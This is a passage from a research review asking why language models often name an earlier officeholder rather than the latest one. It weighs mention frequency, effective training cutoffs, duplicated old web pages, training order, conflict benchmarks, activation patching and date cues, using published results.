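*m* is the holder's mention count plus one, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and *t* is the number of years in office before the training cutoff. *r* is 1 for the holder at cutoff and 0 for everyone else. The sum runs over everyone on the holder timeline up to the cutoff, and the three β values are the weights to estimate.

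If the model only matched proportions of text, the weight on mentions would be 1 and the other two weights would be 0. In the scandal example, that again gives A 36%, B 55% and C 9%. If only tenure mattered, with a weight of 1, A would get 75%. For C to overtake B despite B's sixfold lead in mentions, the weight on being the latest holder would have to exceed the natural logarithm of 6, about 1.8. Frequency bias would appear as a clearly positive weight on mentions and a weight on being the latest holder that is too small to overcome such gaps in mentions.

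A late handover with little coverage could look like frequency bias, because C would have few mentions under either explanation. Comparing offices where C has about the same number of mentions but A has different numbers would tell the two apart. If the model failed to learn about C, extra mentions of A should not make it less likely to name C. Including the number of years since each person left the post would also help identify models whose knowledge is out of date.

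Researchers could start the timelines from the benchmark built by Hossain and colleagues, but it consists of pairs of successive holders, and only 208 of the pairs, about 2%, involve chief executives. It also leaves out people whose tenure fell below a minimum length, which removes some of the most useful cases, those of people who held a post briefly but made a lot of news. Researchers would need to add those people back and extend the pairs to full timelines.

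OLMo is a suitable model because its training text is searchable. But simple name searches would be risky, especially for someone like Michael Bloomberg, who shares a name with a news company. When Gottesman and colleagues compared ways of finding mentions, the share of correct results stayed above 97% for their tagged index but fell to 27% for a search that ignored capitalisation and included alternative names. Researchers could apply their tagging method to part of OLMo's data and count statements about who holds the office separately from other text linking the person to the organisation. Also counting each person's mentions unrelated to the office would show how much general fame contributes, as it may have done for Zidane.

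Researchers could record the model's choice by adapting the method of Christoph and colleagues, who gave a model one complete statement for each possible answer and ranked the statements by probability. Including every former holder as an option would show which name ranked first and by how much. Longer-serving holders will usually be mentioned more often, so the effects of tenure and mention count might be impossible to separate in a random sample of offices. The sample should therefore include many offices where the longest-serving, most-mentioned and latest holders are three different people.

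## Why might training text favour an earlier name?

A long-serving holder usually has more mentions than a recent successor, but the gap depends on how quickly the amount of text grows. As an illustration, suppose A held an office for eight years and B has held it for the last 18 months before the training cutoff. While in office, each appears in the same proportion of everything written. If people write the same amount every year, B has 1.5 of the 9.5 years' mentions, or 16%. If the amount grows, B's 18 months fall when there is the most text. When each year brings *g* times as much text as the year before, B's share is

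$$\text{share}_B = \frac{1 - g^{-1.5}}{1 - g^{-9.5}}$$

| Yearly growth in text | A's share of mentions | B's share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| none (*g* = 1, the limit of the formula) | 84% | 16% |
| half as much again (*g* = 1.5) | 53% | 47% |
| double (*g* = 2) | 35% | 65% |

B is mentioned more often than A if the volume of text grows by more than about 57% a year. Frequency therefore doesn't always favour the earlier name, even when A has served more than five times as long.

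It is hard to tell which row is closest to real training data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that documents became longer over the years in three datasets built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but total volume also depends on the number of documents. Developers also choose how much text to take from each period. The news collection used by Dhingra and colleagues has the same number of articles for each year, so it resembles the first row. This may help explain why their undated model struggled with short-lived answers.

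The calculation leaves out the burst of news when someone takes office. Suppose each appointment brings as much coverage as six normal months. With text growing by half each year, this raises B's share from 47% to 52%, because A's appointment came eight years earlier, when there was far less text. But stories about B's appointment usually also name A, the person B is replacing. If they all do, B's share falls back to 47%.

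People also continue to write about A after A leaves. Without the bursts, if A still gets a fifth as much coverage as B during B's 18 months, B's share falls from 47% to 43%. But some of those later mentions, such as "former chief executive A", should count against A because they make clear that A has left the office. A raw count of names can therefore overstate the support for A.

### Old pages in new web crawls

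The calculation also counts each page only once, on the date it was written. A 2015 profile that names A as chief executive may still be online in 2023, and a new crawl can collect it again. *TiMoE* (2025), which divides training text into periods by collection date, acknowledges that each period may contain much older text.

In an extreme case, every page stays online, a crawler collects all of them every month, and nobody removes the copies. A page from A's first month appears 114 times in the training data, while a page from the last month before the cutoff appears once. B's share drops to 3% if text volume is constant, and from 65% to 29% if volume doubles each year. Real datasets are less lopsided because pages disappear, crawls miss many of them, and developers remove duplicates.

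To measure how much old text remains, Cheng and colleagues searched training data for copies of the Wikipedia pages they had used to estimate effective cutoffs. They indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens from several training sets and retrieved the ten closest matches to each page. They kept a match if its edit distance from at least one monthly version of the page was less than 20% of its length, and assigned it to the month it most resembled.

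In the RedPajamas data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of the copies from web crawls dated from around mid-2019, which matches the effective cutoff. Cheng and colleagues identify two causes of such early cutoffs, one of which is that new crawls contain a lot of old text. For example, a 2023 Common Crawl release has many versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016. Adding a recent crawl therefore adds old statements about officeholders along with new ones.

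The other reason is that software for removing duplicates misses many near-copies. In the data for FalconRW, a model trained only on web pages, two versions of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty had passages that differed only in their footnote numbers. Some exact copies also survived, including ten copies of a text about the actor Adam Sandler in RedPajamas. FalconRW's developers had removed every page from Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites remained. The model's perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from around January 2020, three years before the last crawl in its training data.

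Duplicates can also make a model more current. The Pile's developers deliberately included its Wikipedia copy three times, which helps explain why models trained on the Pile matched that copy so closely. When Pythia, one family of these models, was trained on the Pile without duplicates, the close match disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, towards the dates of the crawled copies. The number of copies of each version seems to matter more than the date of the newest one. Model size made no difference to the effective cutoff within the Pythia and LLaMA families.

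News articles, which mostly keep their original wording, gave a different result. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity on *New York Times* articles by month of publication and found that it rose in early 2020, when the last crawl in the Pile ended. They could run this test only on models whose crawls stopped before 2021, but it suggests that a model can have learned fairly recent news and an old version of a company's encyclopedia page.

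### The same wrong name without a rival

An early effective cutoff can produce the same wrong answer as frequency bias, even when the training text contains only the earlier name. Suppose B replaced A as a company's chief executive 18 months before the model's reported cutoff, but the newest training text about the company dates from two years before that cutoff. None of the text names B as chief executive, so the model names A whether A has 50 mentions or 50,000.

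RedPajamas is less clear-cut, because its data contained newer versions of the Wikipedia pages among the more numerous old copies, and the two explanations overlap. A model whose perplexity is lowest on a 2019 page may still have learned the name that a 2023 version added.

### When the newer name comes last

Developers usually shuffle training text, so a model may learn from an article about a successor before it learns from an older one about the predecessor. Training on newer text last might therefore make the model more likely to name the successor.

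Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Carpe Diem*, tested this with T5-large, a 737-million-parameter model. They trained it on Wikipedia as of February 2023, then on the passages that changed in each of the next six months. For facts that had changed, they used GPT-3.5 to write questions with one outdated and one updated answer. After the last round of training, the model gave the outdated answer to 2.10% of that month's questions and the updated answer to 2.05%. It assigned the outdated answer a higher probability than the updated one for 51% to 53% of questions, depending on the month.

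The experiment by Kim and colleagues is better evidence that T5-large learned little from the updates than that well-established old answers resist replacement. They conclude that models fail to drop outdated knowledge, but T5-large had little of it to begin with. Before any updates, it gave the outdated answer only 2.2% to 2.8% of the time and ranked it above the updated one for 52% to 54% of questions. The extra training changed that second share by only one or two percentage points.

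The updates made the model forget facts that had not changed, lowering its accuracy on them from 5.17% to 3.11%, but it gave outdated answers about as often as before. *TiC-LM* (2025) examined training on a much larger scale, using 114 monthly Common Crawl releases, and found that models trained only on the newest releases got significantly worse on older ones. A model can thus lose much of what it learned from older text and still give a particular outdated name.

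Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to update to small gradients. A gradient measures how strongly a training example would change each of the model's weights. Passages with edited facts produced much smaller gradients than passages with new facts, possibly because an edited passage looks so much like the old one. For example, "The chief executive of X is B" differs from "The chief executive of X is A" only in the name.

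Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, studied updating with invented people, which let them control every mention. Each of 25,000 people appeared 1,000 times in records dated from 2000 to 2024, with about ten changes of employer. Zhao and Zhu trained one model on each person's records in date order and another on the same records shuffled. They then taught both models replacement facts, and counted the training steps until the new answer became more likely than the strongest old one. The count closely followed

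$$N \approx \frac{\log P_{\text{old}} - \log P_{\text{new}}}{\eta A \lVert g_0 \rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the old answer's initial lead. In the denominator, η sets the size of each training step, *A* is a fitted constant, and the last term is the size of the initial gradient. When the records had no dates, models with 110 million parameters needed 88 steps after shuffled training and 51 after training in date order. For models with 682 million parameters, the figures were 118 and 49. The models trained in date order needed fewer steps mainly because their initial gradients were more than twice as large.

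The order of training records also affected how a model answered undated questions. Zhao and Zhu started with a model trained on shuffled records, half of them dated, which gave the latest answer 25% of the time. They then trained it further on records it had already seen. It gave the latest answer 93% of the time when each person's recent records came in date order, but 22% when the same records were shuffled. The mention counts were identical, so a name's share of mentions alone cannot explain which name a model gives.

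Without a date, the best prediction gives each name a probability equal to its share of the mentions, as in the tally of sentences about X's chief executive. Zhao and Zhu show that this holds for any stretch of the training text. A stretch of shuffled text resembles the whole dataset, so the long-serving A may have the largest share. At the end of text in date order, almost every mention is of the latest holder. Shuffling also helps because the model has to use any dates in the text to tell A from B. Models trained on fully dated, shuffled records answered questions about past years well, while those trained in date order mostly gave correct answers only for the latest records.

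Zhao and Zhu also tried the method on real facts, such as who coached Tottenham Hotspur. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it gave the latest answer to undated questions 42% of the time before the extra training and 98% afterwards. The training included questions of exactly this form with their answers, so the gain doesn't show how well the model would answer questions about other offices.

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two 6-billion-parameter models on ordinary web text from Common Crawl, one on releases from 2018 to 2025 in date order and the other on shuffled releases from 2020 to 2024. The date-ordered model had more current knowledge, while the shuffled model did best on older facts, "possibly due to increased factual repetition". The models differed in the years covered as well as the order, and the questions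 named a year and mostly concerned sport and awards. Even so, the shuffled model's performance across years looked nearly the same after an eighth of its training as at the end, so more training on the same mixture did not make its knowledge more current.

Fabre and colleagues found a similar delay when they tested recent open models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3, both released in 2025. The models did worse on facts from 2023 and 2024 than on those from 2020 and 2021, even when the newer facts predated the models' cutoffs.

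A model might also store some information about when it learned a fact. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that fine-tuned models represent the order in which they learned things, but left open whether models trained from scratch do too. If the training text was shuffled, that order would reveal little about which holder is the latest.

### Different patterns of error

An early effective cutoff sets back a model's knowledge of all offices by a similar interval. The effect of frequency bias varies by office because it depends on the ratio of mentions between the earlier and later holders. If text volume is constant over time and both holders receive equal coverage, the successor's mentions take as long to match the predecessor's as the predecessor spent in office. That could be two years for one office and 20 for another. Heavier coverage of the successor or growing text volume can shorten the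 period.

Suppose a model has a reported cutoff at the end of 2023 but an effective cutoff at the end of 2021. The table covers three invented offices, each with an earlier holder A and a latest holder B. For each office, it shows the name the model would give and the name it would give if its knowledge were current but it always chose the most-mentioned holder.

| Office | B took over | Mentions of A to B | With an early effective cutoff | With frequency bias |
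|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank governor | January 2018 | 3 to 1 | B | A |
| Football coach | July 2022 | 1 to 3 | A | B |
| Chief executive | July 2022 | 3 to 1 | A | A |

Unlike the chief executive's name, the other two would help identify the cause. Llama 2's tendency to give answers from 2019 looks like a general shift, although an average over thousands of questions could hide large differences between offices.

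The shift may differ between offices. Each source has its own effective cutoff, so a model could have learned a football coach's name from recent news and a chief executive's from an old company page. Pęzik and colleagues add that a model may absorb knowledge differently in its original training, in continued training on new text, and in later stages that teach it to follow instructions.

The ratio of mentions also tends to change with the time since a handover, because B gains mentions with every month in office. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing offices that changed hands in the same month and have the same sources covering them, but differ in their ratio of mentions. If an early effective cutoff were the cause, a model would name A for nearly all of these offices or B for nearly all of them. If frequency bias were the cause, the model would name A more often where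 the ratio of A's mentions to B's was higher.

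## Is the newer name missing from the model or only outweighed?

The newer name is sometimes missing and sometimes only outweighed. Some models have learned it and still rank the older name higher, but researchers have demonstrated this in only a minority of cases. In the largest test on officeholders, 2% to 13% of a model's preferences for the older name met the criteria for being outweighed, depending on the model. In many of the other cases, the model may never have learned who took over.

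### A test on 8,746 handovers

Hossain and colleagues built their benchmark from Wikidata's records of heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each item is a handover between 2010 and 2024, with an older name and a newer one. The two terms could have a gap or overlap of at most 60 days, and the earlier holder had to have served at least 180 days. Software checked these rules, but annotators had not yet finished reviewing a sample of 200 handovers.

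Hossain and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen-2.5. All four are base models, trained to continue text but not to answer questions. The researchers supplied both names and compared their probabilities, rather than letting a model write its own answer. They averaged the log-probability over the tokens in each name so that long names were not at a disadvantage.

The researchers tested each question with and without a date cue from the newer holder's term, such as "As of 2021". A parametric temporal conflict occurs when the model favors the older name without the cue and the newer name with it. The formal definition requires the model to favor the newer name by a wide margin, but the count included cases with any margin.

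The newer name could also score higher by chance when a model knows neither person. Hossain and colleagues therefore added a recovery filter, which keeps a pair only if, when the question contains the date, the newer name's average log-probability is at least −3, or about 5% per token.

| Model | Older name ahead, plain question | Newer name ahead, dated question | Pairs passing the filter | Conflicts among those pairs |
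|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 47.5% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 47.6% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 54.0% | 49.7% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 50.5% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

Heads of state had the most conflicts, from 6.6% to 23.5% of pairs before filtering, depending on the model. The benchmark has only 183 handovers between heads of state, so 23.5% is about 43 handovers.

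### Close to a coin toss

A model choosing between the two names at random would prefer the older one 50% of the time. With this many pairs, 53% is unlikely to be due to chance, but a model could reach it while knowing very little. For example, a model that guessed on nine pairs out of ten and preferred the older name in 80% of the rest would reach 53%.

The results for dated questions are more revealing because the date always fell in the newer holder's term. A model that knew the holder timeline would nearly always have put the newer name ahead, but Llama did so for about half the pairs. Many of the offices are obscure. For example, the benchmark includes more than one place called Fântânele, a Romanian village name. Some of the handovers also came too late for Llama to have learned about them, since its training data ended in December 2023 and the benchmark runs to 2024.

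The date also moved some answers in the wrong direction. In Llama, it switched the preference from the older name to the newer one in 7.3% of all pairs, but the share with the newer name ahead rose by only 4.5 points, from 46.0% to 50.5%. This means 2.8% of pairs must have switched from the newer name to the older one. For the smallest Qwen model, the corresponding figures are 2.4% and 1.9%.

A date in the newer holder's term should not make a model switch to the older holder. When it does, the cause is probably the new wording, which can reverse pairs that were almost tied. If the wording reverses equally many pairs in each direction, it could account for more than a third of Llama's conflicts and about four-fifths of the smallest Qwen model's, before the filter removes any.

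Hossain and colleagues also tried giving the date as a prefix, such as "In 2021:", before the plain question. This put the newer name ahead in 61% to 81% of the conflicts that had passed the filter. Because they had selected those conflicts for the newer name winning when the question began with "As of", this result measures how often the effect holds when the wording changes. An instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact, with no date, put the newer name ahead in only 15% to 42% of these conflicts.

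### A low bar for knowing a name

The recovery filter is easier to pass than 5% per token suggests. A four-token name passes if its total probability is at least about one in 163,000. The later tokens of a well-known name are easy to predict from the first, which raises the average log-probability. Suppose a model gives the first token a probability of one in 10,000 and each of the other three 90%. The average is about −2.4, so the name passes, although the model would almost never begin an answer with it.

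A famous footballer who became a coach may therefore be a plausible answer to a question about the club because of their fame, even if the model never learned of the appointment. Testing the names of famous people who never held the office would show how often this happens.

One result supports the filter. When Hossain and colleagues raised the threshold from −3 to −2, the conflict rate among the remaining pairs rose from 10.3% to 13.9% in Llama and from 4.1% to 6.9% in the smallest Qwen model. If names that barely passed were producing most of the conflicts, a stricter filter should have lowered these rates.

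The models' free-form answers give much weaker support to the idea of hidden knowledge. Hossain and colleagues let the four models answer freely on between 32 and 87 conflicts each, using greedy decoding. With the date prefix, the newer name appeared in 1% to 15% of answers. Without it, the older name appeared in 0% to 10% and the newer one in 0% to 21%. Most answers named someone or something else, or gave no name at all, as when a model answered that Sri Lanka's head of state is the president.

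Base models often continue a question instead of answering it, so a chatbot might do better. But these results also show that a conflict between two supplied names doesn't mean the model would answer with the earlier holder, because the comparison leaves out every other name it might have given.

Hossain and colleagues also could not tell from a model's internal state which questions involved a conflict. They trained a simple classifier for each model and tested it on organisations and places absent from its training data. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random conflict above a random pair without one, was between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier for Mistral flagged 146 of the 1,337 test pairs, but only 16 of these were conflicts, and it missed another 55.

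### Changing the answer from inside the model

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer updates the model's working state, a long list of numbers for each token. Hossain and colleagues altered these states to see which changes would make the model rank the newer name above the older one.

For *activation patching*, the researchers ran the model on the dated question and saved the last token's state at one layer. They then ran the plain question and replaced its last token's state at the same layer with the saved one. Patching at the most effective layer reversed 72% to 85% of conflicts. Patching in roughly the first 60% of the layers had almost no effect.

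This locates where the dated and plain questions start to lead to different answers. It adds little evidence that the model knows the newer holder, because the dated question had already put the newer name ahead in all these cases. Copying a late state also copies much of the answer. In Llama, copying worked best at the last layer, after which the model only has to turn the state into scores for the next token.

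The steering test took the average change that a date makes to the model's state and added a multiple of it to the state for the plain question. The control was a random change of the same size. The date-based change brought the newer name ahead in 29% to 62% of conflicts, depending on the model, compared with 18% to 31% for the random change. The difference was large in Qwen-2.5-7B (62% against 18%) but small in Mistral (29% against 24%). Since random changes reversed so many preferences, many of the conflicts were probably close to a tie.

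A change to the model's state, calculated from one group of organisations and tested on another, reversed 32% to 54% of conflicts. It also changed the preferred name in 15% to 22% of pairs without a conflict. It worked at least as well when applied in an early layer, where patching did almost nothing. The experiment shows that a specific change to the model's state can favour the newer name, but not that the preference for the older name is stored in one place.

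### When a model has certainly seen both versions

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, reduced the uncertainty about what a model has learned by adding invented facts to its training text. They created biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, either the person's university or employer. They continued training four models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each, on this text, and also trained a copy of each model without the contradictory biographies.

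Each model gave the second version for about half of the 1,000 people with conflicting biographies. We would expect this split if the answer depended on mention counts, since each version had appeared in one biography and neither was marked as the latest. But Pham and colleagues did not vary how often each version appeared, so the experiment does not test whether extra mentions would make a model favor one version.

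In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became more certain of an answer until layer 40. After that, the clean copy became still more certain, while the other became less certain. The other models tested showed the same pattern, so the answers seem to compete in the later layers.

Pham and colleagues then inserted states from the clean copy into the conflicted one. They replaced the output of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. In the single most effective layer, this switched the answer in 21% to 67% of planted conflicts. The range fell to 14% to 43% when they repeated the test with facts about real people and things from DYNAMICQA. Even those conflicts were partly artificial, because the researchers had trained the models on passages containing substitute facts.

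Pham and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention. In the planted conflicts, more of the influential heads supported only one of the two answers. Heads that mattered in at least half of the cases changed no more than 29% of answers about real subjects. The researchers therefore doubt that models have one general mechanism for settling conflicts. They suggest that separate pathways retrieve each version and that the stronger signal determines the answer. This would explain how a model could store a newer name and still give an older one, though they could have missed a shared mechanism.

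A date in the prompt might change the balance between the two pathways. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found attention heads that respond to a year. Their questions asked about offices such as the presidencies of Argentina and South Korea and the chief executive posts at Hewlett-Packard and Chrysler. When they switched off two of these heads in Llama 2, the average probability of the right answer for the year fell from 29.7% to 25.6%, and holders from other years became more likely answers. For facts that do not change with time, the average probability of the right answer fell only from 61.8% to 61.7%.

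The effect was larger in Phi-3-mini, where switching off one head reduced the figure from 35.4% to 26.0%. The model still kept most of its ability to answer by year, so other parts must contribute. In the South Korean example, the names from other years gained most around changes of president. Park and colleagues used only prompts that specified a time, so their results help explain how a date can lead a model to a name, but not which name it gives when the prompt has no date.

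### Choosing an answer and producing one

Offering the current answer in a list is another way to look for hidden knowledge. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) describe the evolveQA benchmark in *When Facts Change*. The comparison of multiple-choice and free answers cited in *ViAdminShift* used this benchmark, which has up to 922 questions about changes to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and about disease outbreaks. For each of 12 models, they ignored documents dated after its training cutoff when deciding which answer was current.

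The models answered 12% to 51% of questions correctly in their own words and 53% to 76% in multiple choice. Where they had given an outdated answer in their own words, they chose the current option in multiple choice for 32% of questions about outbreaks, 41% about Microsoft's services and 45% about Amazon's. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models had the newer information but failed to recall it.

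Some of those choices could be guesses, which would be right 25% of the time with four options. If the models either recognized the correct answer or guessed at random, they recognized it in about 10% to 27% of these cases. That estimate could be too low, because a model that favored an outdated option would choose it instead of guessing.

Nakshatri and colleagues also asked about facts in the same fields that had not changed. The results for Amazon's services show how much the question format matters even when no older answer competes:

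| Model | Changing facts: free answer | Changing facts: multiple choice | Stable facts: free answer | Stable facts: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 27.0% | 63.3% | 46.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.6% | 60.0% | 55.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.8% | 64.5% | 34.7% | 71.7% |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, multiple choice raised scores by 36 points on both changing and stable facts. For the other three models, it raised scores by four to six points more on changing facts than on stable ones. Most of the gap between formats therefore seems to come from recognition being easier than recall. The lower scores on changing facts still suggest that older answers interfere in both formats. But none of the questions concern officeholders.

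*ViAdminShift* gives stronger evidence that a model can contain an update without using it. Of 67 models, at least 20 contained information about Vietnam's 2025 merger of provinces, but 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. Adding a date raised that share to as much as 100%. Zhao and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from Llama 2, whose answers became more current after fine-tuning on unrelated questions.

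This effect may be stronger for provinces than for officeholders, because an old address contains names from before the reform, which could point a model towards the old province. The old provinces had also appeared in text for many years, while the new ones had existed only since July 2025. That fits frequency bias, but a single reform cannot show how the effect changes with the number of mentions.

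### Does frequency decide which name is ahead?

Hossain and colleagues compared four models to test their frequency-recency hypothesis, but the comparison is inconclusive. The rate of conflict rose from the smallest Qwen model to Llama, but the models differ in training data and cutoff as well as size. A model that has learned more of the newer names also has more opportunities for conflict, regardless of how often each name is mentioned.

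The benchmark results are broken down by kind of office and year of handover, but not by the older holder's tenure or by number of mentions. The data would allow a comparison by tenure, since the older holders had served from 180 days to 17 years. For the three larger models, conflicts were most common among handovers in 2020 and 2021. This may reflect how much text about each successor the models had seen, but the benchmark doesn't include counts of that text.

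The overall preference for the older name also doesn't show whether the newer name is missing or outweighed, because the newer name in a pair is not always the latest holder. For example, one pair is Nicolas Sarkozy and François Hollande, who had both left the French presidency well before these models' cutoffs. In a long timeline, some predecessors will have more mentions than their successors and others will have fewer. In the scandal version of the four-holder example, a model that always favoured the most-mentioned name would choose the newer name between A and B but the older one between B and C. Such a model could easily end up near 53%.

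The conflicts mostly occurred in different pairs from one model to another. Of the 1,287 pairs with a conflict in at least one model, only six had one in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared 38, but Mistral and Llama also had far more conflicts in total. If the conflicts had been distributed at random, Mistral and Llama would have shared about 39 and the Qwen models about eight. Hossain and colleagues tentatively infer from the overlaps that similarly recent training data matters more than a shared design, but both overlaps are about five times what chance would produce, so they do not favour either explanation.

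### How many cases remain open?

The conflict rates of 4% to 10% describe the pairs that passed the filter. To find out how often an older name hides a known newer one, it is more useful to start from all the pairs in which the older name was ahead. Multiplying the published rates by the number of pairs gives approximate totals:

| Model | Pairs with the older name ahead | Conflicts passing the filter | Share |
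|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4,640 | 101 | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4,760 | 248 | 5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4,720 | 481 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,720 | 596 | 13% |

For the other 87% to 98%, missing information is one possible explanation. Llama has about 4,130 such pairs. Only about 2,960 pairs in the whole benchmark failed its filter, so in at least 1,160 of the 4,130, the newer name passed but still ranked below the older one even with a date. Llama may contain little information about those successors beyond their names, or it may contain the appointment but link the predecessor to the office too strongly for a date to change the order.

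The 13% could therefore be too low if a date fails to bring out some names that Llama has learned, or too high if changes in wording or the newer holder's fame produced some of the conflicts. The share might be quite different for the offices people ask about most, because the benchmark samples handovers recorded in Wikidata, not users' questions.

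## Does a date, a document or a search bring out the latest name?

A model might name a former officeholder because it treats an earlier year as the present. If so, telling it the date should lead it to give the latest name, if it has learned that name. A document or a web search could supply the name even if the model hasn't learned it. Dates and documents often help, but neither works every time. Assistants that could cite web pages still named former officeholders in 2025.

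### Which year does a model treat as the present?

The answer depends on how researchers ask. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* compares two methods. The first is the verb-tense estimate. The researchers gave a model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there", and compared the probability that the next word was a past-tense verb ("was" or "were") with the probability of "is", "are" or "will". The implied present is the first year for which the past tense is less likely:

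$$\text{implied year} = \min\{\,y : P_y(\text{past}) < P_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

The second method is to prompt the model for the current year in ten different ways. The two methods disagreed for the base versions of OLMo2, an open model whose training data ended in December 2023. The verb-tense method gave 2023 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 2024 for the one with 7 billion, but the years the models stated averaged 2011 and 2016. The smaller model's answers varied widely with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on instructions and replies, both models answered 2023 every time they gave a year.

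A date in the prompt can change the year a model states without changing the year its verb tense implies. The researchers tested every year from 1900 to 2250 by putting "The current year is" and the year into the system prompt, the instructions that software places before a user's message. One version of OLMo2-1B, which they had fine-tuned with a dated system prompt, stated the supplied year 94.6% of the time. Its verb tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time and never implied a year outside 2019 to 2030. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

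Those results come from one small model, and others varied a great deal:

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Verb tense matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Most of the 351 years are decades or centuries from the present, so this test is much harder than what a chatbot normally faces, which is a shift of a year or two from its training cutoff to the day of the user's question. Even so, a model that correctly repeats today's date may still complete other sentences as it did before. Editing the weights of OLMo2-1B could move either year, but an edit that moved one had little effect on the other.

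### Eighteen "most recent" facts

If a model names earlier holders of a post because it answers as of an earlier year, its answers to different questions should all fit roughly the same year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested this with 18 recurring facts, each in three wordings. Six concerned political officeholders, such as the most recent British prime minister and the most recently elected German chancellor. The rest included Olympic host cities, Nobel prizes and the Chinese zodiac.

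The two base versions of OLMo2 gave a current answer to 4% of the 108 prompts. They gave a real but outdated answer to 81% and named no valid title-holder for the other 15%. The marking was lenient: an answer counted as current if it had been right on any day in 2023, so the 2022 Nobel prizewinners would have passed.

The answers implied scattered years, which a single mistaken date can't easily explain, especially since the prompts asked for the "most recent" holder or winner and the models' verb tenses implied 2023 or 2024. The base models stated the years 2011 and 2016, which look closer to the old answers, but they gave those years a probability of only about 6%. That is too weak and changeable to count as a stable estimate of the date.

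We would expect scattered answers if each name depended on the text about its own office or prize. But these models were small and may never have learned many of the newer answers.

Fine-tuning made the answers more current, but it also taught the models to decline. They refused 54% of the prompts and gave invalid answers to 5%. The paper reports that 25% of their answers were current. It doesn't make clear whether refusals count in the total, but the share is well above 4% either way. The year the models stated also moved to 2023, but fine-tuning changes so much that the new year may not be the reason for the better answers. The researchers did not test whether a date in the system prompt changed the names. Hossain and colleagues attached a date to the question, which produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of selected conflicts.

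An informal demonstration from 2025 suggests another reason to be cautious about inferring which year a model assumes. Asked to answer "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" in one word, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 said yes. It gave the same answer about George Washington, and when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. A person would normally take "December" to mean last December, but the model seems to have accepted any December in which the statement was true, rather than assuming one particular earlier year.

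A famous date may sometimes lead a model to assume a particular year. GPT-4.1 named Adolf Hitler when asked who ruled Germany on 7 December, the date of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on that day were Nazis, it gave "yes" a probability of about 100%, compared with 20% for 12 December. But these were a handful of unusual questions, and the one about Obama included his name, so it doesn't show which president the model would have named if asked who was in office.

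### How well do models match people to dates?

Adding a year removes the ambiguity, but models don't use years consistently. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested 18 models on a dataset called TimeStress. It covers 2,003 well-known facts from Wikidata that had ceased to be true before 2021, such as Barack Obama's presidency. For each fact, they kept the answer fixed and changed the date in the question. A model passed a comparison if

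$$P(\text{Obama} \mid \text{question about 2011}) > P(\text{Obama} \mid \text{question about 1998})$$

On average, each fact had 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones, spread across years, months and exact days. The five best models preferred the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. But models rarely got every comparison right for a given fact. Gemma 2 27B, the most consistent model, did so for about 10% of facts when the dates were years, and for 6% when months and days were included.

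Some of the errors were surprisingly large. Ammar Khodja and colleagues took facts for which a model chose correctly in at least 95% of comparisons, and examined the wrong dates it still preferred. They measured how far each date was from the middle of the period when the fact was true. In 28% of cases, the distance was at least the full length of that period, which for Obama's eight-year presidency would mean a date before 2005 or after 2021. In 9% of cases, it was at least three times the length.

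The precision of the date also mattered. When one of the five most consistent models made no errors on a fact at one level of detail, such as years, it still made at least one at another level in 38% of cases. A model may therefore answer differently for "In 2023" and "On 14 March 2023", even if the same person was in office all year. This matters for chatbots because software often gives them the date as an exact day.

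The models also gave an answer a higher probability for the years when a fact began or ended than for years when it was clearly false. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest that training text mentions these years especially often alongside the fact. If they are right, a prompt that gives the year of a handover could favour the departing holder as well as the new one. A later year from the successor's term would be safer.

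TimeStress cannot show directly whether a date brings out the latest holder, because each comparison involves only one name. A model could link Obama more strongly to 2011 than to 1998 and still rank another president above him in both years. The dataset also leaves out facts that lasted three years or less and anyone still in office in 2021. TimeStress does suggest that a model that answers a dated question wrongly may still have learned of the handover.

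### Can a model find the last name in a list?

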